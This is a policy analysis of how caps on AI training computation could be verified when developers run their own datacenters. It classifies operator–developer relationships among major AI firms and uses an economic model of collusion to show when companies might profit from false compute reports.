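# Checking training limits when AI developers run their own datacenters

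## How a training limit would be checked, and by whom

A training limit is a rule about how much computation a company may use to train a single AI model. Models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude get their abilities from training, a long calculation that adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, to improve the model's outputs. Using more computation in training has generally produced more capable models, so several researchers who worry about very capable models have proposed limiting it. Many proposals would have the company that runs the datacenter do much of the work of checking compliance, since it already measures its customers' usage to bill them. At Google, Meta and xAI, however, the company that runs the datacenter also trains the models, so it has no customer to bill for that training.

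### What the limit counts

The size of a training run is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) that go into it. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, typically the multiplication or addition of two numbers. A training run is any computation that optimises a model's parameters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines it broadly, to include both pre-training, the first long pass over a very large dataset, and post-training, the later rounds that refine the result. This makes it hard for a developer to avoid the count by renaming part of the work.

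AI models are trained on AI chips, which are processors designed mainly for AI calculations. Nvidia's H100 is the usual standard of comparison. A cluster is a group of linked computers, typically with several AI chips in each, that can work on one job together. A datacenter is the facility that houses, powers and cools clusters. The developer is the company that trains the model, and the operator is the company that runs the datacenter and holds its usage records. A cluster is self-operated when the same company is both developer and operator.

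A run cap is a legal limit on the total FLOP that may go into training one model. Run pre-approval is a rule that a run above a stated size may start only with a regulator's permission. Both depend on the same sum:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second of each chip × share of the peak actually reached × seconds

Scher and colleagues calculate how long sixteen H100s would take to reach a given amount of computation, assuming they run at half their peak speed on 8-bit numbers, a coarse format that chips can process quickly. The group performs about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so it reaches 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 FLOP in two years. An operator can do this calculation, known as compute accounting, without looking inside the model. It knows the chips and hours from its billing system and can estimate the other inputs.

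### A cap, and permission below it

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe, so their draft treaty of November 2025 sets low limits. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states that bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The treaty would also ban post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP, to limit how far companies can build on models that predate it. Many of those models took more than 10^24 FLOP to train, and their weights are already public and cannot be recalled.

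DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the cap. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, says leading models now take roughly 10^27 (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). His figure is a round number, and he was arguing a case, but if it is anywhere near right, the cap is about a thousandth of what leading models now use.

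Scher and colleagues set the cap low because they would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it. They therefore limit computation instead and choose a cautious value. A fixed cap also permits more capable models over time. By the estimate they rely on, the FLOP needed to reach a given level of ability fall threefold every year. At that rate, a run exactly at the cap two years from now would produce a model that takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train today. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods and lets a technical body change the thresholds, subject to an American or Chinese veto.

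For a run in the middle band, the government concerned reports the plan in advance, with the training code, the data and the estimated total. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility must both approve the plan in writing. The technical body can later order a pause if the partly trained model shows worrying behaviour.

To back up its rules on training runs, the draft also requires any cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares such a cluster to what a well-funded university lab owns. The threshold is sixteen because, by the arithmetic above, anyone training on that many unmonitored chips would need two years to reach the cap. Large datacenters may stay where they are and in private hands, so a company that trains models on its own chips could continue to do so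 even under a cap this strict.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a more gradual route that a single country could take. Companies would first notify the government of planned runs at the frontier. Later, the government would ask for a risk assessment before each run, perhaps in the form of a safety case, which is a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. Builders of nuclear power plants have to make similar arguments. In time this could become pre-approval, as with rocket launches and certain hazardous biology experiments, and a run would go ahead only if the regulator was satisfied that the risks were low. Belfield thinks this would add little burden, because only a few companies attempt such runs, once or twice a year, and they plan them carefully anyway. In parallel, the route would add regular usage reports from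 the largest datacenters, audits, and the halting of runs that break the rules.

Pre-approval requires a regulator to judge whether a developer's safety case is good enough, while a cap only requires it to measure the size of the training run. Pre-approval requires that measurement too, because a developer could otherwise avoid applying by understating the size of its run.

### What is law in December 2026

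No binding cap on training runs appears to be in force anywhere as of early December 2026, although the evidence is much better for the United States than for the EU or China. The American executive order of June 2026 asks developers to voluntarily give the government early access to new models, and AI Central's *Free to Build* (2026) notes that the order puts no binding constraints on development. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September, but it does not legally compel them to change what they do, as a former official who negotiated binding security agreements with companies points out in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. A bipartisan House draft would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would stop states from regulating the development of models for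 three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Such a disclosure requirement would still let developers decide how large their training runs are.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, came closer to proposing a training limit in an outline for legislation that he published on 30 November. Its fifth rule would let the authorities block the training or deployment of a model whose abilities pass certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). This is closer to pre-approval than to a run cap, because the trigger is ability and the outline as reported names no FLOP total. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further and have a bill to ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic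 CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and what they will do about AI is still unclear, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

Several laws and bills contain a FLOP number, usually as a threshold that triggers extra duties rather than a cap. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A company could lawfully have trained a model with ten times that much computation, as long as it reported the run. Belfield lists the EU's AI Act among the other measures that tie scrutiny to computation in this way.

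The safety bill that Anthropic drafted and circulated in Congress in October 2026 also uses a threshold, 10^25 FLOP, to define which models count as frontier systems, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The bill would let the government block the release of a model that imminently risks killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, as reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026).

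A cap is harder to check than a reporting threshold. With a threshold, it may be enough to learn that a company crossed it, even some weeks later. Whoever checks a cap needs a fairly exact total while the run is still going, and has to get it from a company that stands to lose the model if the total is too high.

### Regulator, operator, developer

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) sets out a checking system with three parties. The regulator makes the rules. The developer tells the operator what it intends to run or has run. The operator compares this with its own machines' records and reports any discrepancy to the regulator, which investigates. This arrangement appeals to the regulator partly because each operator serves many developers and very few operators have enough chips for a frontier run. The operator also already has most of the relevant data and controls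 the chips.

Heim and colleagues give the operator four roles:

- **Securing.** The operator protects the premises, the machines and the network, for example so that thieves cannot copy a model's weights.
- **Record keeping.** It keeps high-level data on who used how much. If a model later causes harm, investigators can use these records to trace it to the customer who trained it.
- **Verifying.** It actively tests what customers report. A developer might declare that it used its chips to train several small models, and the operator would check whether the pattern of use fits that story or looks like one large run.
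- **Enforcing.** It withholds computation from customers who break the rules. It could, for instance, refuse to provide chips for a run above the threshold until the developer proves that it has the regulator's approval.

Some of these roles are closer to ready than others. Operators already keep usage records and cut off customers, and Heim and colleagues rate both as highly feasible. They think operators could probably learn to recognise large-scale training from technical data such as network traffic and chip activity. But in 2024 operators could not check which data went into a model without directly seeing the customer's code or data. A run cap needs only the easier checks, because it concerns only whether the work was training and how large it was.

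Banks must verify who their customers are, keep records and act on suspicious transactions, which lets governments follow money they could not watch directly. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, apply this model to cloud computing, in which companies rent out computers remotely. Cloud providers would verify the identity of anyone who uses more than a set amount of computation, keep records on them, report those who match a high-risk profile, and deny access to entities of concern. The threshold would be a total number of operations, which providers can calculate from the chip-hours they bill. When Egan and Heim wrote, American cloud companies did not have to verify their customers' identities. Executive Order 14110 covered part of the proposal, for foreign customers only, and the Department of Commerce proposed rules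 to implement it. Heim and colleagues wanted the same for domestic developers.

The comparison works fairly well for a developer that rents all its chips from one operator. It is weaker when the developer splits a run among several operators so that each sees an amount below the threshold, much as a launderer spreads deposits over many banks. Heim and colleagues suggest that operators share some information with each other and track how fast a customer uses computation as well as the total. They also want spot checks on the operators, and possibly licences for them, because a regulator that relies on operators has to know that they are doing their job.

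### When the operator is the developer

All of this assumes that the developer rents its computing from another company. Suppose the cap is 10^24 FLOP, and a developer rents 1,000 H100s from an operator that has no stake in the developer's success. The developer declares a ten-day run, which at the speeds given earlier comes to just under 0.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The run actually lasts 24 days and uses about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, about twice the cap. The operator has billed for 24 days and has no reason to lose money by pretending the run was shorter, so the regulator receives conflicting figures from the two companies.

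If the developer runs the same chips for the same 24 days in its own datacenter, there is no invoice. The people who keep the usage logs answer to the same management as the people who wrote the declaration, so the regulator's only figure comes from the developer.

A company that runs its own datacenters still has reason to fill two of the four roles. It will secure its model, which it wants to protect anyway, and it will probably keep records, if only to manage its machines. But it would also have to verify its own statement and enforce the limit by refusing itself chips.

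Both papers address this gap. Heim and colleagues insist that a large technology company should not escape the rules by labelling its usage internal or by failing to name itself as a customer. Egan and Heim are more tentative: they say it could be desirable for such companies to monitor and record their own use, and they call for more research. Extending the duty to these companies is sensible and would at least make a false record an offence, but there would still be no second company with its own figures to check the record against. Heim and colleagues accept this when they ask for additional outside scrutiny wherever the operator and developer are the same firm or close partners, because they think such firms have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports.

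Under a more recent proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), each AI company would log all the computation it uses, sort it by purpose and publish the shares, so that outsiders could see whether it was moving chips away from making models more capable. Dean and Larsen judge their baseline method not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to game the logs. They argue that additional auditing could keep the error at around 6 per cent even during a slowdown.

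## Finding out who owns, runs and uses each cluster

A datacenter's name doesn't reliably show who could check the work done inside it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the world's AI chips, lists a site in Texas as OpenAI Stargate Abilene, but the chips there belong to Oracle. Colossus 1 in Memphis belongs to xAI, which makes the Grok models, but Epoch AI lists its user as Anthropic, one of xAI's competitors. Before relying on usage records, a regulator has to know which company keeps them and what that company stands to gain from the developer.

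When a cluster is not self-operated, its operator is either linked to the developer or independent of it. A linked operator benefits when the developer does well, because it owns shares in the developer, takes a cut of its revenue or depends on it as a customer. An independent operator has no stake in the developer beyond an ordinary customer contract. The class depends on both who runs the chips and who uses them, so one building can fall into two classes. Google's chips form a self-operated cluster when Google trains its Gemini models on them, but Google is a linked operator when it rents chips to Anthropic.

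### How to class a cluster

A regulator can class a cluster by asking five questions:

1. Who owns the building, and who owns the chips? The owners will have leases, invoices and power bills, but they may never log in to a machine.
2. Who administers the machines? The administrator can start and stop jobs, and decides what the machines log and how long the logs last.
3. Who keeps the usage logs and sends the bills? This is usually the administrator. But a company that rents out whole machines, on which the customer installs its own software, may know only how many it rented out and for how long.
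4. Does the operator own shares in the developer or receive part of its revenue? The regulator should also ask whether the developer owns shares in the operator.
5. How much of the operator's income comes from this developer?

The operator is the company that administers the machines and keeps the logs, even if it owns nothing on the site. If the developer is also the operator, the cluster is self-operated. This includes clusters where the developer rents the building and chips but runs them with its own staff. The developer receives an invoice for the rent, but nobody else records what the chips did. Companies under common ownership count as one.

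An operator that is a separate company counts as linked to the developer if the two are connected by shareholdings or a revenue share, or if the operator depends heavily on the developer's business. Any cut-off for dependence will be somewhat arbitrary, but 10 per cent of revenue is a starting point. US accounting rules require a listed company to disclose when one customer brings in at least that share, although it need not name the customer. In doubtful cases it is safer to treat the operator as linked. This may waste some of the inspectors' time, but treating a linked operator as independent could leave a false report unchecked.

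Public data answer only some of these questions. Epoch AI finds datacenters through news, company announcements and satellite images, and uses permits and company disclosures to estimate each site's power and chips. By its own count, it can name the chip owner at 86 of 96 sites and the user at 71, and it grades its confidence in each name. It doesn't record who administers the machines or keeps the logs, which is the information that identifies the operator. A regulator would have to get that from the hosting contracts, and would need the legal power to demand them.

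Company filings help with shares and income, though sometimes indirectly. *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026) points out that the price Anthropic pays for xAI's chips became public through a filing by SpaceX, xAI's parent company. Anthropic's own draft prospectus was still confidential.

### What the FTC found inside three partnerships

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, can order companies to hand over internal documents for a study. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to do so. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes what its staff found. The documents run only to September 2024, and the staff merged or blacked out many details to protect trade secrets. The report often says that "at least one" partnership had a certain term without saying which partnership.

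The partnerships gave the cloud companies significant equity in the developers. Press reports had claimed that all three partnerships also included a share of revenue, and internal documents confirmed this for more than one. Amazon and Google reportedly hold non-voting shares in Anthropic. Both count as linked to Anthropic because they gain if its value rises.

Much of the invested money comes back to the investor. According to press figures collected by FTC staff, Google had invested about $2.55 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic had promised to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud. This complicates the question about income, because some of what the operator earns from the developer is money it had invested. A large share of income may also overstate how much the operator depends on the developer. One cloud company reasoned in internal documents that it risked little by building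 for its partner, since it could resell the machines or use them itself if the partner ran out of money.

The partnerships also gave the cloud companies a lot of information about the developers. At least one cloud company tracked its partner's revenue weekly, and at least one contract required the developer to share financial and performance data. The cloud companies also had access to model specifications and development methods. In at least one partnership, employees of one company could spend most of their time working inside the other, and one respondent described these employees as the main way technical knowledge passed between the two companies. A linked operator may therefore know more than an independent one about whether a run broke the cap, but also have more reason to keep quiet about it.

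The FTC staff also found that some of the companies had considered whether a cloud company might buy its partner developer outright. If that happened, the developer's clusters would become self-operated on the day the sale closed, perhaps with no visible change at the datacenter. A regulator would have to classify clusters again whenever ownership or a major contract changes.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

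Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. In 2020 it announced a supercomputer built for OpenAI alone, which it ranked among the five largest publicly known. In January 2023 the two companies renewed the exclusive arrangement and announced that Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, would run all of OpenAI's work. By October 2024 Microsoft had reportedly invested $13.75 billion. FTC staff also reported that one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years, and that Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the rights, people, computing power and data to continue the work itself.

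In those years a regulator could have obtained a nearly complete account of OpenAI's computing from one company, but that company had billions of dollars invested in OpenAI.

OpenAI (2025) announced an agreement on 28 October 2025 that loosened the arrangement. Under it, Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent of OpenAI's reorganised business, worth about $135 billion. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, but Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. Microsoft also became free to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, alone or with other partners. According to The Decoder, the previous terms had ruled this out until 2030. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, told Fortune (2025) that the company could now pursue its own superintelligence while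 still working closely with OpenAI, and that this had required large investments in chips. Microsoft's datacenters therefore count as self-operated when used for its own models and as linked when used for OpenAI's.

On 27 April 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced a further amendment. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI may sell all its products through any cloud. Microsoft remains OpenAI's main cloud partner and a major shareholder. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, with a new cap on the total. The news site index.vn gives the share as 20 per cent. Under the 2025 agreement, these payments would have ended once an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but they now continue regardless of what OpenAI's technology achieves. Once the payments reach the cap, Microsoft will receive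 no share of further revenue, but the value of its shares will still depend on OpenAI's success.

OpenAI depends on Microsoft more than the reverse. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, calculate that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft. Microsoft takes in hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so it could survive losing OpenAI's business. Microsoft is a linked operator mainly because it owns shares in OpenAI and receives part of its revenue.

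### The compute thresholds in the 2025 agreement

One clause in the October 2025 agreement resembles a private run cap. If Microsoft uses OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before OpenAI declares that AGI exists, "the models will be subject to compute thresholds", according to OpenAI's announcement. The thresholds are significantly larger than the systems that trained the leading models of the time. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* interprets them as limits that Microsoft must stay within.

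That is the natural reading, but the announcement gives no number. It also compares the thresholds with "the size of systems", which could mean the size of the cluster rather than the total FLOP of a run. And a threshold could trigger a payment or a review instead of a ban.

Neither company's announcement explains how anyone would check compliance. The contract may give OpenAI a right to audit Microsoft, but the public statements mention none. They do say that, under another clause, an independent panel must verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI.

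OpenAI would find it difficult to check the thresholds because Microsoft would be training on its own clusters and keeping its own logs. A regulator has the same problem with a self-operated cluster. OpenAI would also have to show that the model drew on OpenAI's intellectual property, because Microsoft may train models of any size without it. Use of intellectual property is harder to establish than the amount of computation. A training run inside Microsoft's own datacenters might also never become public. Suspected breaches of other terms have been easier to notice. For example, Microsoft reportedly considered suing Amazon and OpenAI over a $50 billion cloud agreement that it thought infringed its exclusive rights (Quartz, 2026).

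The April 2026 announcement does not mention the thresholds, so it is unclear whether they still apply. The clause shows that two linked companies were willing to write a computing limit into a contract, but it does not include a verification method that a regulator could copy.

### The main cases in late 2026

SpaceX now owns xAI, also called SpaceXAI, and rents some of its capacity to competitors. According to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*, SpaceX disclosed in its prospectus of 20 May 2026 that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, after paying less at first. This comes to $3.75 billion a quarter, more than the $2.5 billion that SpaceX's AI business had lost in a recent quarter. Either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, according to Willison's *Quoting SpaceX S-1*. SpaceX appears to own no part of Anthropic,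 but it depends on Anthropic's business enough to count as linked to it.

Amazon owns non-voting preferred shares in Anthropic. Amazon raised their recorded value by about $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to the quarterly filing quoted in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Anthropic has in turn committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, according to InterCapital. Google reportedly owns about 14 per cent of Anthropic, according to The State of AI, an industry news site. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also keep part of what customers pay for access to Anthropic's Claude models through their clouds, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*.

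Oracle's position is less clear. The companies involved in Stargate, OpenAI's programme of very large datacenters, can differ from site to site, so each site needs its own classification. At the Abilene site, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI lists both companies and the Japanese investor SoftBank as the project's financial backers. Oracle and OpenAI would therefore both lose money if the site stood idle, which is a reason to treat Oracle as linked to OpenAI even if it holds no OpenAI shares.

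CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips, is one of OpenAI's main suppliers. It looks most like an independent operator, since it does not compete with OpenAI in frontier models. But its independence depends on how much of its revenue comes from OpenAI and whether either company owns shares in the other.

The table assumes that each cloud company administers its own machines. A regulator would need to confirm this from the contracts.

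| Operator | Developer | Connection | Date and source | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Google | Same company; holds more AI computing power than any other, mostly in chips of its own design | End of 2025, Epoch AI | Self-operated |
| Meta | Meta | Same company; owns the chips at its Prometheus site | Nov 2026, Epoch AI | Self-operated |
| SpaceXAI (xAI) | SpaceXAI (xAI) | Same company; owns Colossus 2, the largest known AI datacenter | Nov 2026, Epoch AI | Self-operated |
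| SpaceXAI (xAI) | Anthropic | Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month | May 2026, The Deep Dive | Linked |
| Microsoft | Microsoft | Same company; trains its own models | Nov 2025, Fortune | Self-operated |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | Stake of roughly 27 per cent | Oct 2025, OpenAI | Linked |
| | | Revenue share until 2030 | Apr 2026, Microsoft | |
| Oracle | OpenAI | Oracle owns the chips at Abilene; both companies back the project | 2026, Epoch AI | Probably linked |
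| Amazon | Anthropic | Non-voting preferred shares | June 2026, AllMind | Linked |
| Google | Anthropic | Reported stake of about 14 per cent | 2026, The State of AI | Linked |
| CoreWeave | OpenAI | One of OpenAI's main suppliers | 2026, Epoch AI | Independent, unless income or shares tie it to OpenAI |

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. All but Oracle train advanced models or own part of a company that does. A developer planning a run at today's frontier would therefore struggle to find an independent operator with enough chips. Finding one would be easier under a strict cap, because a much smaller cloud company could host the largest run allowed. At the speeds used earlier, 1,000 H100s reach MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days.

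### Where the classes blur

When a cluster is leased, one company may own the building, another may own the chips, and a third may run the machines. Epoch AI warns that the "owner" in its data is the owner of the chips, who may neither own nor operate the facility. The chips may even belong to investors who have no part in running them. According to Smalera, Anthropic was reportedly arranging a chip lease of about $36 billion that would stay off its balance sheet. If Anthropic's own staff ran those chips, the cluster would be self-operated even though Anthropic owned neither the chips nor the building. Anthropic also planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026, but it would not be their operator if Google or another company ran them.

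Shared sites are harder to classify, because the boundary between two classes can run through one building and move from day to day. Anthropic has full access to Colossus 1, but its contract also covers capacity at Colossus 2, and Willison reports that SpaceX trains its Grok 5 model on the clusters covered by the deal. Part of Colossus 2 would therefore be linked and part self-operated. Epoch AI put the site's capacity at the equivalent of 1,475,000 H100s in November 2026. At half their peak speed, 1 per cent of those chips would perform 10^24 FLOP in about 19 hours, so a small error in recording which company uses which chips could hide a run above MIRI's cap.

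Outsiders cannot draw that boundary precisely enough. Google's chips serve Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, as well as cloud customers and Google's other AI products. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates DeepMind's share at the end of 2025 at between 1 million and 2.5 million H100 equivalents. The range is wide largely because Google's internal allocation is uncertain. Google and Meta also rent capacity from other companies, so even they do not train only on clusters they run themselves.

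A developer can also split a run across several operators, which can keep each operator's share below a threshold, as the previous section described. If the developer is itself one of the operators, the regulator also has to add up records of unequal reliability, and it should trust the total no more than the least reliable of them. Suppose a developer performs 0.6 × 10^24 FLOP of training with an independent operator and reports another 0.3 × 10^24 on its own chips. The total, 0.9 × 10^24, is just below the cap, but only two-thirds of it comes from a company without a stake in the result. If the developer actually performed twice what it reported on its own chips, the true total would be 1.2 × 10^24. The regulator could not detect that breach from the independent operator's records, even though they were accurate.

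Even when a developer uses several computing providers, a regulator may not get independent records. Anthropic has deliberately divided its computing among Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others, according to an analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are shareholders in Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026), and SpaceX relies on Anthropic's payments. A regulator could collect usage records from all four and still have none from an independent operator.

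## Working out when a false report pays

Heim and colleagues want extra scrutiny for linked and self-operated clusters because they see "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" there. They argue that the operator and developer both earn more when AI development moves quickly. This is plausible, but a shared interest in progress doesn't guarantee that lying pays, because the regulator may discover the lie and punish both. A simple economic model shows what determines whether lying pays. It also shows that an independent operator can have good reason to lie.

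### Why a supervisor might cover for the company it checks

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole 1985; final version 1986) models an organisation with three levels. A principal wants work done but cannot watch it, an agent does the work, and a supervisor who sees more of the work than the principal does reports on it. When an operator checks a developer, the regulator is the principal, the operator is the supervisor and the developer is the agent.

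Tirole's main example is a factory where a worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and an engineer inspects a sample and reports to the owner. If the owner can see every payment between the other two, the owner can simply pay the engineer a fixed wage, so the engineer gains nothing by lying, and set the worker's pay by the number of faults reported.

Suppose the worker can secretly reward the engineer. Each fault that the engineer leaves out raises the worker's pay, and the two can share the difference. The reports then become worthless unless the owner also sees something else that tends to vary with quality. By the same logic, an operator's report is more useful to a regulator that has other evidence about the size of the training run.

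The hidden reward is often something other than money, because money is easy to trace. Tirole mentions defence contractors that later hire the officials they dealt with. A contractor can always say it hired the official for his talent. A developer could reward an operator with a larger order next year or a longer contract, and a regulator would have trouble proving that the deal was a reward, since companies make such deals all the time.

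Neither side can take the other to court for breaking a secret promise. Tirole therefore expects these deals to hold best between parties that will keep dealing with each other. The agent can also tell whether the supervisor has kept its promise, because the agent knows what there was to report.

Tirole disagreed with much of the economics of his time, which favoured long relationships because they give the parties better information and less reason to exploit each other. He argued that they also make side deals easier to enforce, so less of the truth may reach the top. He called any long-run relationship "vertical integration", whether or not one company owned the other. His argument therefore applies most directly to linked operators that have served the same developer for years.

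### The condition for a side deal

The calculation below is much simpler than Tirole's model, which also covers how hard the agent works and how much risk each party will accept. It uses six quantities:

- **V** is the value to the developer of a run above the cap.
- **k** is the cost of arranging the side deal, including the cost of disguising the payment and the risk of betrayal.
- **p** is the chance that the regulator detects and punishes the breach even though both companies stay silent.
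- **F_D** is the fine on the developer.
- **F_O** is the fine on the operator for hiding the breach.
- **W** is the operator's reward for reporting it.

We assume that both companies care only about how much money they make on average, and that the developer keeps V even if the regulator catches it, because a fine does not take away its head start.

An operator that reports the breach receives W. If it stays silent, it gives up W and faces an expected fine of p × F_O, so it will want a side payment of at least W + p × F_O.

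A developer that obeys the cap gains nothing extra. If it breaks the cap and the operator stays silent, it gains V but pays k and expects to lose p × F_D in fines. It would therefore offer the operator at most V − k − p × F_D.

The two can agree on a payment if the most the developer would offer exceeds the least the operator would accept:

V − k − p × F_D > W + p × F_O

Moving both fines to the right-hand side gives the condition for collusion to pay:

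V − k > p × (F_D + F_O) + W

The size of the side payment has dropped out, because it only determines how the companies divide the gain.

If one company is both developer and operator, it has nobody to bribe, so k vanishes. W vanishes too, because no second company is there to collect a reward for reporting the first. With F as the total fine, a breach pays when:

V > p × F

### A worked example

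The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a run above the cap is worth $5 billion and a side deal costs $0.5 billion to arrange. The regulator has a 30 per cent chance of catching a breach that both companies hide. The fines are $10 billion for the developer and $2 billion for the operator, and the reward for reporting is $1 billion.

| In billions of dollars | Separate companies | One company |
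|---|---|---|
| Gain from the breach | 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 | 5 |
| Expected fines and lost reward | 0.3 × 12 + 1 = 4.6 | 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 |
| Outcome | Collusion loses 0.1 | The breach gains 1.4 |

The separate companies narrowly decide against colluding, but the single company breaks the cap, even though the total fine and the chance of being caught are the same. Merging the two companies raises the net gain from cheating by $1.5 billion, $1 billion of it because the reward is no longer available and $0.5 billion because no side deal is needed.

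To deter the single company with a $12 billion fine, the regulator would need a better than 42 per cent chance of catching it, since 5 ÷ 12 is about 0.42. But a breach is probably harder to detect within a single company than between two separate ones. When an independent operator hides a breach, the invoices and payments still appear in two companies' books, and an investigator might get them from either. A company that runs its own cluster leaves no second set of books, and it can delete its own logs.

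The lower the chance of detection, the larger the fine has to be to outweigh a gain of $5 billion:

| Chance of detection | Fine needed to deter one company |
|---|---|
| 42 per cent | $12 billion |
| 30 per cent | $17 billion |
| 10 per cent | $50 billion |
| 5 per cent | $100 billion |

The example supports Heim and colleagues' claim about companies that run their own clusters, but only when V, the value of the run, is between $3.6 billion and $5.1 billion. Outside that range, making the operator a separate company doesn't change the outcome. If the run were worth $3 billion, neither the single company nor the separate companies would gain by breaking the cap, and at $6 billion all of them would.

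A regulator will not know V and can only roughly estimate p and k. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) adds that the cost of a side deal varies with the stakes and with the parties' attitudes to risk. The model is therefore more useful for showing whether a policy encourages or discourages false reports than for predicting what a particular company will do.

Heim and colleagues suggest outside scrutiny and a whistleblower scheme, both of which would raise p. They also propose rules to keep operators sufficiently independent of their customers, possibly as a condition of an operating licence or of access to advanced chips. These rules would keep k high and preserve the operator's reason to report. Using competition law to limit the closest partnerships would do the same.

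### When the breach has already happened

So far the developer has decided in advance whether to break the cap, but a run might also pass it by accident, for example because a team misjudged how long training would take. The developer is then certain to be fined $10 billion if the operator reports the breach, and faces an expected fine of $3 billion if the operator stays silent. The operator's silence therefore saves the developer an expected $7 billion, or $6.5 billion after the cost of arranging the deal. The operator would still accept a payment of $1.6 billion, which covers its lost reward and its own expected fine. The two companies can therefore both gain by hiding an accidental breach, even though they would not have planned a breach together.

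Doubling the developer's fine makes this worse. The developer could then offer up to $13.5 billion, while the operator's price would stay at $1.6 billion. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) reaches the same conclusion in a model of shareholders, a manager and an auditor. A heavier punishment for the manager raises the bribe the manager may offer, so the shareholders have to spend more to keep the auditor honest.

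A regulator that raises the developer's fine should therefore raise the operator's reward as well. With the original fine of $10 billion, the reward would have to exceed $5.9 billion for the operator to prefer reporting an accidental breach. The regulator could pay the reward out of the fine. When one company is both developer and operator, the regulator cannot offer the company such a reward, but it could still reward an employee.

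Kofman and Lawarree also compare two kinds of auditor. In their model, internal auditors cost nothing but may collude, while external auditors cost money and never do. They show that the best contract may involve sending external auditors at random, which costs less than sending them every time. An operator that checks its own company's training runs resembles the internal auditor.

In the worked example, suppose an external audit always finds a breach. If the single company had a 30 per cent chance of being caught without an audit, auditing slightly more than one run in six would deter it. If that chance were only 10 per cent, the auditors would have to cover more than one run in three.

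These rates depend on external auditors never taking bribes, which Kofman and Lawarree assume but do not show. Tirole also recommends independent auditors but warns that they are not a complete answer. He notes that countries that set up a special police force to watch the police still have to ask who watches the special force.

### What a shareholding changes

A linked operator that owns part of the developer may keep quiet without a bribe. Suppose it owns 27 per cent of the developer, about the same as Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, and a run has already passed the cap. The fines and the other figures are still invented, and each dollar the developer is fined lowers the total value of the developer's shares by a dollar.

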